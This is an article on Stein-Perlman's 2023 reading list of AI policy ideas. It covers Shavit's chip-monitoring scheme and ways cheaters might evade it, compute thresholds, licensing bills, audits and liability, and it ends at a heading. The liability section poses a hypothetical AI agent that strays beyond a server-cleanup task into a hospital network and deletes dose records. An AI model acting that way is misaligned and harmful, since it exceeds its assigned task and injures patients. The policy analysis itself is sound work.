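# "AI policy ideas: Reading list", the 2023 EA Forum post by Zach Stein-Perlman

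## The post, its author and how it is organized

*AI policy ideas* is an annotated reading list of proposals for how governments could reduce the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Zach Stein-Perlman posted it on the EA Forum and LessWrong on 17 April 2023. The EA Forum is the main discussion board of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. LessWrong is an older site for discussing reasoning and the dangers of AI. At the time, Stein-Perlman worked at AI Impacts, a small research group in Berkeley, California, that Katja Grace and Paul Christiano founded in 2014 to answer questions about the future of AI that matter for decisions now.

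The list has close to ninety entries, most of them just a linked title with an author and a year. Stein-Perlman occasionally adds a remark ("This piece is great") but makes no continuous argument, so readers have to follow the links to learn why a proposal might work. Stein-Perlman describes the document as "largely from an x-risk perspective". X-risk is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. This is why many entries are about overseeing the development of very powerful models and very few cover subjects such as copyright. Most of the proposals are for governments, especially the US government.

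### Authorship and dates

The EA Forum's *AI governance* index page and LessWrong's *AI Governance* index page both list Stein-Perlman's name beside the title. In its April to June newsletter, AI Impacts (2023) credits "Zach" with compiling reading lists on public policy and on what AI companies could do.

The post was originally titled *List of lists of government AI policy ideas*, and its EA Forum address still contains those words. On 19 April, two days after publication, the forum user Lizka used that title when linking to the post from a repost of *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy* (2023) by Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization. The old title describes only the current opening section, so the post evidently expanded beyond its original scope.

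Stein-Perlman last updated the list on 10 July 2023, so it shows the field as it stood that summer. A comment under the LessWrong copy contains "notes to self" with about twenty more links to "maybe integrate", most of which never made it into the list. On 30 October 2023, the day President Biden issued an executive order on AI, Stein-Perlman added that the list had not been updated for months and that there was "lots of new stuff", much of it from the AI summit that Britain was about to host.

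Stein-Perlman published a companion list, *Ideas for AI labs* (2023), on 24 April, a week after the original post. It uses the same scheme to collect measures that companies building advanced AI could take themselves, such as testing their models for dangerous abilities or holding back research that would help others build stronger ones. It refers to the policy list as "Stein-Perlman 2023". When a commenter wanted three or four short readings instead, Stein-Perlman replied that this would fill a different niche, since the companion was mostly for AI strategy researchers, not busy laymen, and was "certainly not meant to be read cover to cover". The policy list is organized the same way and is presumably meant for the same readers.

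Stein-Perlman's later work focused more on AI companies. On 31 January 2024, in *Zach Stein-Perlman's Quick takes*, a thread of short notes, Stein-Perlman announced having left AI Impacts. Later that year Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch, a site that scored AI companies on safety, and in October posted a new reading list on how such companies should govern themselves.

### Four kinds of entry

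Stein-Perlman sorts most of the entries by kind of text, under the headings "Lists", "Levers", "Desiderata" and "Ideas". The distinctions are easier to see when applied to a single aim, such as a government's wish to ensure that nobody trains a dangerous model undetected.

Put that way, the aim is a desideratum, which is a quality that a good policy or outcome should have and does not specify how to achieve it. The entries under this heading are mostly statements of principle, such as the Asilomar AI Principles, which the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit, published in 2017, and the AI principles that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted in 2019. Such statements are easy to agree on, which makes them useful but also weak, because a government can endorse "no secret training of dangerous models" without knowing whom to inspect.

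A policy lever is a power or instrument that a government or another actor can use, whatever the aim. The promising one here concerns compute, the computing power used to train or run a model, which researchers often measure in operations. Compute comes from specialized chips, and the US government already controls exports of the most advanced ones. It could use that same power to hold back a rival's army, favor a domestic industry, or learn where large numbers of chips end up. Sources in this section, such as a 2021 review of the US government's tools by Fischer and colleagues, list powers of this sort but leave open what to do with them.

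An entry under "Ideas" proposes a specific way to use a lever to achieve an aim. The government in the example could adopt licensing, which would forbid training a very large model without prior approval from an authority. The law would then have to define "very large", which is often done with a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which the rule applies. Officials would also need a way to catch companies that exceed the threshold without applying for approval. In the first entry under "Ideas", a 2023 paper, Yonadav Shavit addresses this enforcement problem by proposing a scheme for monitoring compute to check compliance.

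Finally, "Lists" gathers documents that each contain many ideas. Muehlhauser's is a good example. Two of its twelve proposals serve the aim directly. Under the first, the government would track cutting-edge chips and require a license to assemble large numbers of them. Under the second, it would require a license to develop a frontier model, meaning a model at or near the highest level of general capability at its time. Another proposal would require safety testing that includes an outside audit, which is an examination of a developer or model against set criteria. Another would clarify AI developers' liability, meaning their legal duty to compensate those they have harmed.

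A document of this length can show how proposals depend on each other more easily than a paper on one idea can. Muehlhauser warns that security rules for frontier models would be hard to implement if developers did not need a license, and that undeclared chips could make other controls on compute pointless. A reader who found licensing and security rules as separate entries under "Ideas" would have to work out the connection alone.

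The rest of the post groups texts by where they appeared or collects those left over. A short section headed "other policy guidance" is followed by eight proposals from newspapers and magazines, including *The Economist*, *Wired* and *The New York Times*. Next come replies that research groups and companies sent when governments asked for comment. A "See also" section includes texts ranging from a research agenda on AI governance to the EU's AI Act.

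### Hard cases

Stein-Perlman cites Shavit's paper twice in the post. He cites the whole paper under "Ideas" and only its "Discussion" section under "Lists", presumably because that section covers several policies while the paper as a whole develops one scheme. The post sorts texts by kind, so different parts of one paper can belong under different headings. The companion list also includes the paper, under transparency, beside work on auditing and certification.

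Standards are harder to classify. A technical standard sets out how to build, test or manage something, and private or international bodies outside government write many standards. Even where a public agency does the work, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) did with its framework for managing AI risk, companies may be free to ignore the result. Stein-Perlman puts standards under "Levers", with the caveat that they are "largely a non-government lever". This is correct under the definition above, which allows a lever to belong to any actor. But most of the section concerns what governments can do, and a reader who assumes the same of standards will expect too much of governments. A legislature can write an existing standard into law, but it does not run most of the committees that draft standards.

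Liability raises the opposite difficulty, because it has its own cluster of sources under "Ideas" although existing liability law is, on a strict reading, a lever. Courts were holding manufacturers liable for defective products long before AI was a concern, and in one of the sources, a 2019 piece, John Villasenor looks to products liability law as a way to address harms from AI. Strictly, only a proposal to extend or clarify that law is an idea.

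Stein-Perlman explained his choice of section for one paper. Cohen and Osborne's *Crafting Legislation to Prevent AI-Based Extinction* (2023) began as evidence to a British parliamentary committee, so it could have gone with the other replies to requests for comment. He filed it under "Ideas", noting that it "is really a policy proposal". That is sensible, but some of the other replies may be policy proposals too.

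Someone browsing will hardly notice this, but a reader looking for a particular subject has to search several sections. The material on compute, for example, is spread across "Lists", "Ideas" and the replies to a British government review of computing capacity. Stein-Perlman saw the problem and wrote in one of the notes to self, "Maybe I should organize by topic..." The companion list partly does this. It keeps the four categories but divides its ideas by subject, with headings for coordination between companies, transparency, publication practices and access to models.

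### How to read it, and how far to trust it

Stein-Perlman advises reading the first five or so lists carefully, noting which ideas deserve a closer look, and skipping the rest of that section. The lists overlap enough to make this reasonable. The second is Muehlhauser's, and the fourth is *Policymaking in the Pause*, an FLI brief whose seven recommendations Stein-Perlman had reproduced in a 15 April post, *FLI report*. Five of the seven have a close counterpart in Muehlhauser's list: outside audits, control over compute, liability, measures against model leaks, and funding for safety research. The other two, national AI agencies and standards for AI-generated content, do not. A third or fourth list will probably add even less, and readers would do better to study one proposal in detail.

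A strikethrough means only that Stein-Perlman expects a source to be less useful to the post's readers, and the post gives no reasons for individual cases. The struck entries are still legible, so a specialist can tell sources that were considered and demoted from ones that Stein-Perlman never found.

The order of entries is also slightly informative. Stein-Perlman sorted some of them roughly by relevance to existential risk, quality and influence, but admits that "sometimes I didn't bother" and to not having read everything. Of the sources under "Ideas", Stein-Perlman writes, "I haven't even skimmed all of them". An entry near the top of "Lists" is therefore a recommendation from someone who knew the literature, while one halfway down "Ideas" may have been included only because its title seemed relevant. Stein-Perlman also doesn't endorse every idea included. The companion list contains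 watermarking, which means putting a detectable mark on a model or its output, though Stein-Perlman says there that he is "not excited" about it.

The largest gap Stein-Perlman admits is in international policy. He writes that the post is "largely missing policy levers beyond domestic policy" and names international relations, international organizations and standards as missing. He understates the coverage of standards, which have half a dozen sources under "Levers". He is right that levers are largely missing for the other two. The post includes international policy ideas, such as a proposal for an intergovernmental panel on AI and a newspaper piece calling for an international agency, but very little on the powers states could use to create such bodies or make each other comply. In a footnote, he describes international agreements as "particularly important and neglected" and offers a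 single source, on lessons for AI treaties from nuclear arms control verification, along with two pointers to work on military AI.

### Two other ways to organize the material

Abi Olvera, of the think tank Rethink Priorities, built a database of policy ideas, with one idea per entry. It opened with 443 ideas, which Olvera had gathered between mid-2022 and early 2023 from Google Docs, correspondence, public reports and an existing database on global catastrophic risks. Where possible, each idea is rated from very low to very high on impact, feasibility, specificity and confidence. Impact is the policy's expected effect, feasibility is the extent to which someone could carry it out, and specificity is how clear and definite the idea is. Confidence applies to the impact rating, so that readers can tell a considered "low" from a guess.

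Ratings let readers filter and compare ideas in ways that a reading list doesn't allow. One preset view shows only ideas rated fairly high on impact and feasibility but lower on specificity or confidence, where further research might help most. Someone about to meet officials from a US agency can filter for ideas that concern that agency. The government in the earlier example could, in principle, compare licensing chip clusters with licensing models to see which looked more feasible.

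Olvera acknowledges that most of the ratings were made quickly, without expertise or careful analysis, and that nobody else reviewed most of the choices. Olvera's database has no column for the harm that an idea might do. It also contains ratings that use "confidence" in two senses. GCR Policy, the team behind the catastrophic-risk database, mostly defined it as confidence that an idea is good, so an idea that the team was sure would achieve little should score low, whereas on Olvera's definition the same idea scores high because the rater is sure. Olvera's database therefore lets users filter out the ideas that came from GCR Policy. Stein-Perlman's signals, an idea's place in the order and a line through its title, are coarser, but they do not look more exact than they are.

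Anyone can open Stein-Perlman's post, but Olvera's users have to apply, and Rethink Priorities favored people at institutions that work mainly on existential risk. The restriction was needed because many contributors had never meant their documents for the public. Stein-Perlman's section of lists ends with an entry for "various private lists and works in progress", which is much the kind of material that Olvera persuaded people to share.

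The legal scholar Matthijs Maas took a wider view in *Advanced AI governance* (2023), a literature review for the Institute for Law & AI. He divides the field into three parts: work that clarifies the problem, work that identifies options, and work that prescribes. Stein-Perlman had already listed a draft of the review under "Levers" and called it "excellent", and Maas thanks Stein-Perlman for comments.

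The aim of preventing anyone from training a dangerous model undetected would run through all three parts. Questions of fact, such as how much compute a dangerous model needs and who has that much, belong under problems. The options come in three layers: the actors who matter (chip makers and cloud companies as well as states), the levers each of them holds, and the ways others might influence how they use those levers. The proposals come last and include licensing regimes and rules on inputs such as compute.

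In this scheme, Stein-Perlman's "Levers" falls within the options, and "Ideas" and "Lists" fall mostly within the proposals. "Desiderata" doesn't clearly fit anywhere, although the review's section on rules of thumb for good policy is similar. Stein-Perlman takes the danger as given, and nothing in the post corresponds to the first part of the scheme. That is reasonable in a list for people who already accept the danger, but readers who doubt whether compute is the right thing to watch will find little in the post to help them decide.

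The review is far longer than the post, but in the Institute for Law & AI text Maas estimates that it captures at best about 70 percent of the work on many of its questions. Some headings are deliberately left without sources to show where Maas had found little or nothing. Stein-Perlman leaves none of his four categories empty and directs readers to missing material only in the closing remark about international policy. Maas also found more organized work on the nature of the problem than on concrete proposals, the kind of work Stein-Perlman had set out to collect.

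## Monitoring computing power and licensing developers

A government that wants to control the development of powerful models needs to know who is training them and have the authority to stop the training. In Stein-Perlman's list, compute monitoring would provide that information, and licensing would provide the authority. Regulators need monitoring to find developers who don't apply for a license, and they can do little about those developers if no law forbids the training.

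### Shavit's monitoring scheme

Training a useful model can look the same from the outside as training a dangerous one, because both need the same hardware and may differ only in code and data. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (named after a language model that DeepMind announced in 2022), therefore proposes looking for evidence inside the chips. Under this proposal, an inspector working for a government or an international body checks whether a chip owner has kept to an agreed rule, such as a cap on training compute or a ban on certain training data. Shavit assumes that the owner may be a state with skilled hackers and will cheat if it can still appear to comply.

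The evidence is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A large model has too many for one chip, so each chip holds a slice. At random moments, firmware (software built into the chip) would briefly pause the chip and copy its slice into the owner's storage. It would also compute a hash of the slice, a short code that in practice no other data would produce, and keep the hash on the chip or send it to a server that the inspector trusts. The inspector could then detect whether the owner later presented different weights, and the hash itself wouldn't reveal them. The timing has to be random because an owner who knew when the next copy was due could load harmless weights just before it.

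To interpret a slice, an inspector needs a record of the training that produced it. The owner would therefore have to keep a "training transcript" of each run, with the data in order, the settings, and full copies of the weights at intervals. These almost completely determine the weights at any moment, so a false transcript should not produce weights that match the slice on the chip. At first the owner would disclose only hashes of the transcript. The owner would put the transcript itself on a computer cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. Programs there could check it against the rule without revealing trade secrets to the inspector.

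Repeating a whole run to check its transcript would take as much computing power as the original, so the inspector would pick a few stretches, start each from the saved weights, and see whether training on the listed data leads to roughly the next saved weights. The match can't be exact because hardware noise makes even faithful repetitions diverge. This is the least secure part of the scheme. Shavit adapted the method from research on proving who trained a model, and other researchers had already published ways to fool it. One defense is to make the owner commit to the data and settings before training starts, when nobody can know which weights will be copied at random. Shavit sees no obvious way to extend this to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, because the data doesn't exist in advance. This gap matters more now than in 2023 because the leading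 developers have come to rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

Inspectors would also examine a random sample of the owner's chips, checking each one's serial number, reading its stored hashes and looking for tampering. If 1 percent of the chips took part in a forbidden run and each of those holds a hash from it, the chance that *s* random picks all miss is 0.99 to the power *s*, which falls below 10 percent at 230 picks. A larger run occupies more chips, so inspectors need fewer picks to find one. For a stock of ten million H100s, a data-center chip from Nvidia, Shavit calculates that about 6,000 inspections a year would give a 90 percent chance of catching a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations within a month. A run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, would require 2.4 million inspections a year. Using fewer chips for longer barely helps a cheater, because each chip then goes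 through more rounds of sampling.

None of this works if the owner has chips that the inspector doesn't know about, since the owner could train on those and offer the rest for inspection. Shavit wants a directory that links every advanced chip to its owner. It would start at the factories, because fewer than two dozen in the world could make suitable chips in 2023. Owners would then have to report every resale or loss.

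### What the scheme assumes

The scheme depends on three premises: the most dangerous models need very large training runs, such runs need scarce specialized chips, and governments can count those chips.

The premise about scarce chips is fairly solid. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange results, and an H100 can send and receive data at 900 gigabytes a second, compared with 64 for a high-end gaming card. Shavit cites work suggesting that slower chips could also be used, though training would be substantially slower and more expensive.

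Counting chips is harder in practice than in the plan. By 2023 manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features. Export controls give some idea of how hard it is for governments to track chips after a sale. According to Lawfare, Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security concluded that the certifications in the US rule on chip sales to China face "significant verification challenges", partly because buyers can redirect chips once they are inside the country. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that at congressional hearings in December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang denied knowing of any diversion of its chips to China through a company called Megaspeed. A directory would be unreliable if it depended on sellers that can't say where their chips went, although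 one that tracked chips from the factory might have prevented the problem.

A very large training run of 10²⁶ operations would take 10,000 chips about 289 days. This assumes that each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and that training uses 40 percent of that capacity, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Together the chips would perform 4 × 10¹⁸ useful operations a second, so the run would take 25 million seconds.

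| Chips | Operations needed | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10²⁶ | 289 |
| 40,000 | 10²⁶ | 72 |
| 10,000 | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 72 |
| 40,000 | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 18 |

Adding chips makes the run shorter but doesn't change the total computation, so the run still crosses a threshold of 10²⁶. In the lower two rows, a hypothetical training method is four times as efficient, so the developer gets an equally capable model without reaching the threshold.

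### Strong models below the threshold

American policymakers have often set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above it, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A bill in the U.S. Congress, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, used the same threshold to define which models it would cover.

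On 4 December 2026, two of Anthropic's co-founders released figures about its models. Jared Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) gave their pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model compresses text before any reinforcement learning. Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The LessWrong user backslashN, in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), noted that the compute figure includes reinforcement learning and called the news "really bad" for international agreements that rely on verifying compute. McCandlish thinks that much of the recent gain in capability has come from better algorithms, and that a regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ operations may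 miss some strong models.

So a threshold of 10²⁶ operations no longer separates frontier models from the rest, but this does not show that anyone can train a frontier model on a few chips. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" allows for the possibility that the most capable Claude models used more. Nesov reasoned that if one of them needed 3 × 10²⁶ operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, a rival would still need 10²⁶ to match it. Those figures are guesses, but a rule aimed at the most dangerous models only has to cover those trained with the most computing power.

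Defenders of thresholds can also lower them, as Shavit expected they would have to. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers, according to IT之家, even though McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most. A lower threshold requires more inspections. For ten million H100s, Shavit's figure rises from about 6,000 inspections a year to 77,000. With chips three times as fast, it is about 232,000, which Shavit thinks some 232 inspectors could manage, fewer than the 280 who worked for the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2021. But the number of inspections grows in proportion to the world's stock of chips, and continuing to lower the threshold would eventually mean inspecting universities and small firms.

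The best reply is to stop treating the single training run as the thing to measure.

A frontier developer's total compute use makes it stand out even when each of its models falls below the threshold. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) proposes that each company log all the chip-hours it uses, whether for research or for serving customers. This works for well-known companies but does much less against a secret project that copies efficient methods from others, which is the case Shavit's scheme was meant to cover.

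### Muehlhauser's twelve ideas

Three of the twelve ideas on Muehlhauser's list concern hardware. One is the plan, described earlier, to track cutting-edge chips and license large clusters. Another is to require built-in security features on those chips, which could report on a chip's activity without exposing trade secrets, limit its connections to other chips or shut it down remotely. The third is to require large clusters to have a means of rapid shutdown, such as a power switch with no network connection. As far as Muehlhauser knew, most data centers had no such mechanism.

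Five more ideas apply to frontier models. Companies would have to get the development license, protect their models against theft, submit to the outside audit, and report certain kinds of incident, often in confidence. Export controls would cover the models themselves, perhaps only those that cost more than $1 billion to train. They would also cover some remote access, because a rival can use a model's answers to train a smaller copy. The other four ideas are funding for specific kinds of safety research, funding for defensive information security, an antitrust exemption for companies that collaborate on safety, and clearer liability.

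The two licenses would apply to different people. A license for clusters depends on the number of chips, so the developer in the table who trains four times as efficiently on 10,000 chips would still need one. But so would climate scientists, who use the same chips. A license for models wouldn't apply to the climate scientists, but it would require defining a frontier model, which brings back the problem with thresholds.

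Muehlhauser held these views tentatively. None of the ideas was ready for immediate use, and he warned that any of them might do more harm than good.

### Licensing, registration and reporting

In July 2023, the month of Stein-Perlman's last update, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues set out a fuller scheme in *Frontier AI Regulation*. Shavit was one of the 24 listed authors. The paper defines frontier models as highly capable general models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. The definition includes models not yet proven dangerous because such abilities can appear unexpectedly, and a regulator who waits for proof may act too late. Safeguards on a released model are also hard to make reliable, and copies can spread quickly.

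Anderljung and colleagues' scheme has three building blocks. Experts, companies and others would set safety standards and keep revising them. Registration and reporting would show regulators what developers are doing. The options for getting developers to comply range from voluntary certification, through an authority that can punish violations, to licenses for releasing a model and potentially for developing one. At a minimum, the standards would require developers to assess a model's dangers, let outside experts examine it, base the release decision on the assessed risk, and reassess the model when new information comes in. Anderljung and colleagues suggest using a large amount of training compute only as an initial way to identify the models to regulate, and they concede that their definition is too imprecise for a law.

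Registration, reporting and licensing are easy to confuse because all three involve sending documents to an agency. The important difference is that a developer can carry on without a reply after registering a training run or reporting its test results, but must wait for approval after applying for a license. Reporting therefore gives the government information and takes little of a company's time, while licensing gives the government a veto and lets its delays hold up developers' work.

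### Objections to licensing

That veto raises the worry about overregulation, which Anderljung and colleagues share, although they also worry about moving too slowly. In remarks that a reader copied into the comments on Muehlhauser's list, the economist Tyler Cowen said he could accept some of the ideas if officials applied them liberally, noting that new iPhones need regulatory consent without much harm to progress. He was far more hostile to security features on chips, which he saw as the makings of "a complete surveillance society". That objection largely doesn't apply to Shavit's version, which covers only data-center chips and exempts consumer devices. The worry about overregulation is harder to dismiss now that efficient training pushes thresholds down. A license is a modest burden when only a handful of companies need one, but each cut in the threshold adds smaller developers, for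 whom the wait is harder to bear.

Licensing may also protect incumbents, who have lawyers and can shape the rules. *Frontier AI Regulation* lists several authors who worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, although it states that being listed doesn't imply agreement with all of it. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, criticized a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers, calling it weaker than a rival bill and saying it served the company's business interests. If that is right, an incumbent was seeking lighter rules, which would be surprising if it expected strict rules to protect it from competitors. But it was still trying to shape the rules, as the objection says incumbents can.

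Regulators may not know enough to judge a frontier model. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Representative Lori Trahan, would have the government license private verification organizations to assess the largest developers. Policy Gradients praises this for drawing on the industry's specialists. But someone in government has to decide which verifiers are competent. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill establishes the responsible official in a single line of its definitions, then assigns that official many duties. A government that relies on private verifiers needs less expertise of its own, but still enough to notice when a verifier is wrong.

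### Rules in force and bills in late 2026

The compute rules in force mostly require disclosure. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and requires its developer to notify the European Commission. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Senator Scott Wiener's office presented it as a transparency requirement in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, and developers don't need approval under it. According to Lawfare, the US requires licenses to export advanced chips to China and caps shipments at half of each chip's US sales. These export rules don't restrict training within the US.

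The US government does approve models in practice. In July 2026 the Trump administration approved a broad launch of GPT-5.6, after OpenAI had agreed to limit the release at the government's request. The Center for American Progress doubts that the agreement was voluntary, because the administration had already used export controls against Anthropic.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would turn this practice into law. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime, in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model and independent organizations test it. Like the other two major bills before Congress in early December, it would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. None of the three has become law.

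The FRONTIER Act is closer to a reporting requirement. According to *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, the July version would require developers to publish a report on each new frontier model and notify the government of serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models even before internal use. It would also let the government limit the growth of capabilities or the inputs to development, which could include compute. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

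The MONITOR Act still falls short of what Muehlhauser proposed in 2023. Its license applies to release, so a developer could train a dangerous model and use it internally, or have it stolen, before having to apply. Muehlhauser wanted a license for development partly to prevent such leaks. His idea of an off switch has support from Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, who backs a "kill switch" for models that "go rogue", according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

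## Audits, liability and international agreements

The Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023) makes seven recommendations, including mandatory outside audits and liability for harm that AI causes. It appeared three weeks after the institute's open letter asking AI companies to pause their largest experiments for at least six months. The institute wanted governments to act whether or not the companies paused.

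Audits and liability can complement each other, since audits are meant to find problems before anyone is hurt and liability makes the developer pay for any harm afterwards. Both normally depend on national law. The brief contains little beyond that, apart from a remark that a dedicated international body should eventually coordinate national AI agencies.

### Checking what developers claim

If a developer announces that its new model can't help an amateur make a biological weapon, outsiders mostly have to take the company's word for it, because the test results may be trade secrets or dangerous to publish. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020), the first entry in *AI policy ideas*, addresses this problem by calling on developers to make "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements whose likelihood people can judge from evidence and arguments. "Our model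 is safe" is too vague to qualify, but a developer could claim that novices using the model did no better on a set of laboratory tasks than novices using a search engine.

Several of the report's ten recommendations would produce evidence for audits. Standards bodies would decide what records developers of safety-critical systems should keep, and at least one AI lab would measure a single project's compute use in detail. Developers would run red-team exercises, in which testers attack a system as an enemy would, and pay bounties to people who found bias or safety flaws. An outside auditor with secure access to confidential material could then use this evidence to judge whether a claim was accurate.

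Brundage and colleagues recommended only a task force to study how to conduct and fund AI audits. Nobody had yet established good techniques for auditing AI, and the group doubted that a general license for auditors was feasible. They described four possible arrangements, ranging from a government-backed body that could punish developers to an internal audit with published results. Three years later the Future of Life Institute called for much stricter rules, under which accredited outside auditors would have to certify a high-risk system before its release. The developer would first have to show that it had reduced the risks and disclosed those that remained.

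### Regulatory markets

Brundage and colleagues suggested paying for audits through a "regulatory market", an idea from *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, developed the idea more fully in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), which a law journal published in revised form in 2026. They argue that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, while industry bodies that have the skill lack the democratic authority to decide which risks the public should bear.

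Under their solution, the government would set the outcome it wanted and license private regulators that could show their methods achieved it. In the biological weapons example, officials would announce a date by which every frontier developer needed a contract with a licensed testing company. A group of experts would decide which testing companies' methods gave high confidence that a model did not make it easier for terrorists to produce certain toxins. Each developer would choose and pay a licensed company, and could later switch to another.

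The testing companies would compete on cost and efficiency. In theory, they couldn't compete by lowering the safety standard, because the government would keep checking their results and could revoke their licenses. Hadfield and Clark hope that the prospect of profit would attract investors and engineers to build better testing tools. Unlike an ordinary auditor, a private regulator could also impose requirements on its clients and, with the government's authorization, collect fines. The private verifiers in the FRONTIER Act come fairly close to this model.

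### Can an auditor be independent of the company that pays it?

The obvious weakness is that the developer picks and pays the regulator. Suppose a private regulator has *n* clients paying equal fees, and one threatens to leave unless the regulator ignores a bad result. Refusing loses one fee, while giving in risks the regulator's license and all *n* fees. If the government catches such cases with probability *q*, giving in is more profitable whenever *q* is below 1/*n*. A regulator with ten clients therefore has a financial reason to refuse if the chance of getting caught is above 10 percent, but with two clients the chance must be above 50 percent.

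This leaves out reputation and personal integrity, which should help, but it shows why frontier AI is a hard case for the proposal. There are few developers, so each private regulator would have few clients and would depend heavily on each one. Hadfield and Clark concede that a competitive market would be hard to sustain with only two or three companies to regulate.

*Both eyes open* (2023) uses a game-theoretic model to compare two ways for the government to reward private regulators. One is to pay a bounty for each unsafe company they catch. Companies then learn to adjust their behavior to how closely regulators are looking, which gives regulators less reason to improve their methods. The other works better in the model, but requires a government that can find what its regulators missed. It pays regulators all the time, except when the government finds that they missed something they should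 have caught.

Hadfield and Clark make a similar point with two failures. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies had no formal government oversight and were largely safe from liability for their errors. Before two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, the US aviation regulator had too little money to supervise the safety work it had delegated. A government still has to watch private regulators, though it may have only five or ten of them to watch instead of perhaps a thousand companies.

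*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard contracts stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and that people wait before moving between auditing and industry. An "auditor of auditors", modeled on the body that oversees the accountants of US public companies, could revoke accreditation. The paper also calls for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that would make them less dependent on their clients. One simple version would be a levy on all frontier developers, with a public body assigning the auditors.

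Changing who pays wouldn't solve the problem of access. Even an auditor funded by a charity needs the developer's permission to see confidential records, and developers can influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and whether anyone publishes it. The 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues defines four levels of assurance for audits. At the lowest level, which the paper calls the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out serious deception only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible.

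An auditor paid by the developer can be independent enough to be useful, as in financial accounting, but only if the developer can't easily replace the auditor or restrict what it sees, as developers can under voluntary arrangements.

### The promise to hire auditors by the end of 2026

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, which signed an accord with the White House in September 2026, have now made a voluntary promise of this kind. On 3 December they met officials and agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By the same date, each company would also form an internal safety team and announce a process for controls to keep its models from getting into digital systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027,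 and the companies aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by then.

The auditors would therefore start a month before the companies' own standards are due. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges are voluntary and that no date is set for the auditors to finish. Basu (2026) had earlier summed up part of the September terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

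Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord doesn't define who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could both keep the promise, one with a thorough audit and the other with a narrow review by a firm that had helped design the controls. Desai runs a company that sells AI assessments and would probably gain from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these questions open. The promise is still better than having no outside auditor, and a published report with a clear scope would let readers judge how useful the promise was.

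### Three kinds of liability

Suppose a shipping company asks an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, to clear space on its servers. The agent strays into a hospital's network and deletes records of drug doses. A patient gets the wrong dose, is injured and sues the agent's developer. The liability rule determines what the patient has to prove.

| Rule | What the patient must prove | If the developer took every reasonable precaution |
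|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer was careless, and this caused the injury | The developer should win |
| Product liability | The agent was defective, and the defect caused the injury | The patient may still win |
| Strict liability | The agent caused the injury | The patient wins |

Lawyers often call product liability strict too, because a manufacturer can be liable for a defect even if it was careful. In the table, strict liability means the harsher rule that US courts apply to activities such as blasting with explosives, where the victim needn't prove carelessness or a defect. The first two rules can be similar in practice, because a patient who blames the agent's design may have to show that a safer design was feasible at a reasonable cost, which is also good evidence of carelessness.

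Villasenor's piece on the list takes the middle route, product liability. Courts know this area of law well, but they have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. The Future of Life Institute wants strict liability for developers of general-purpose systems and of systems likely to perform critical functions, and joint and several liability where the developer had authorized the use that led to harm. The injured person could then collect the full amount from either the developer or the company using the system, and those two would have to settle who should bear it.

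### Would liability prevent a catastrophe?

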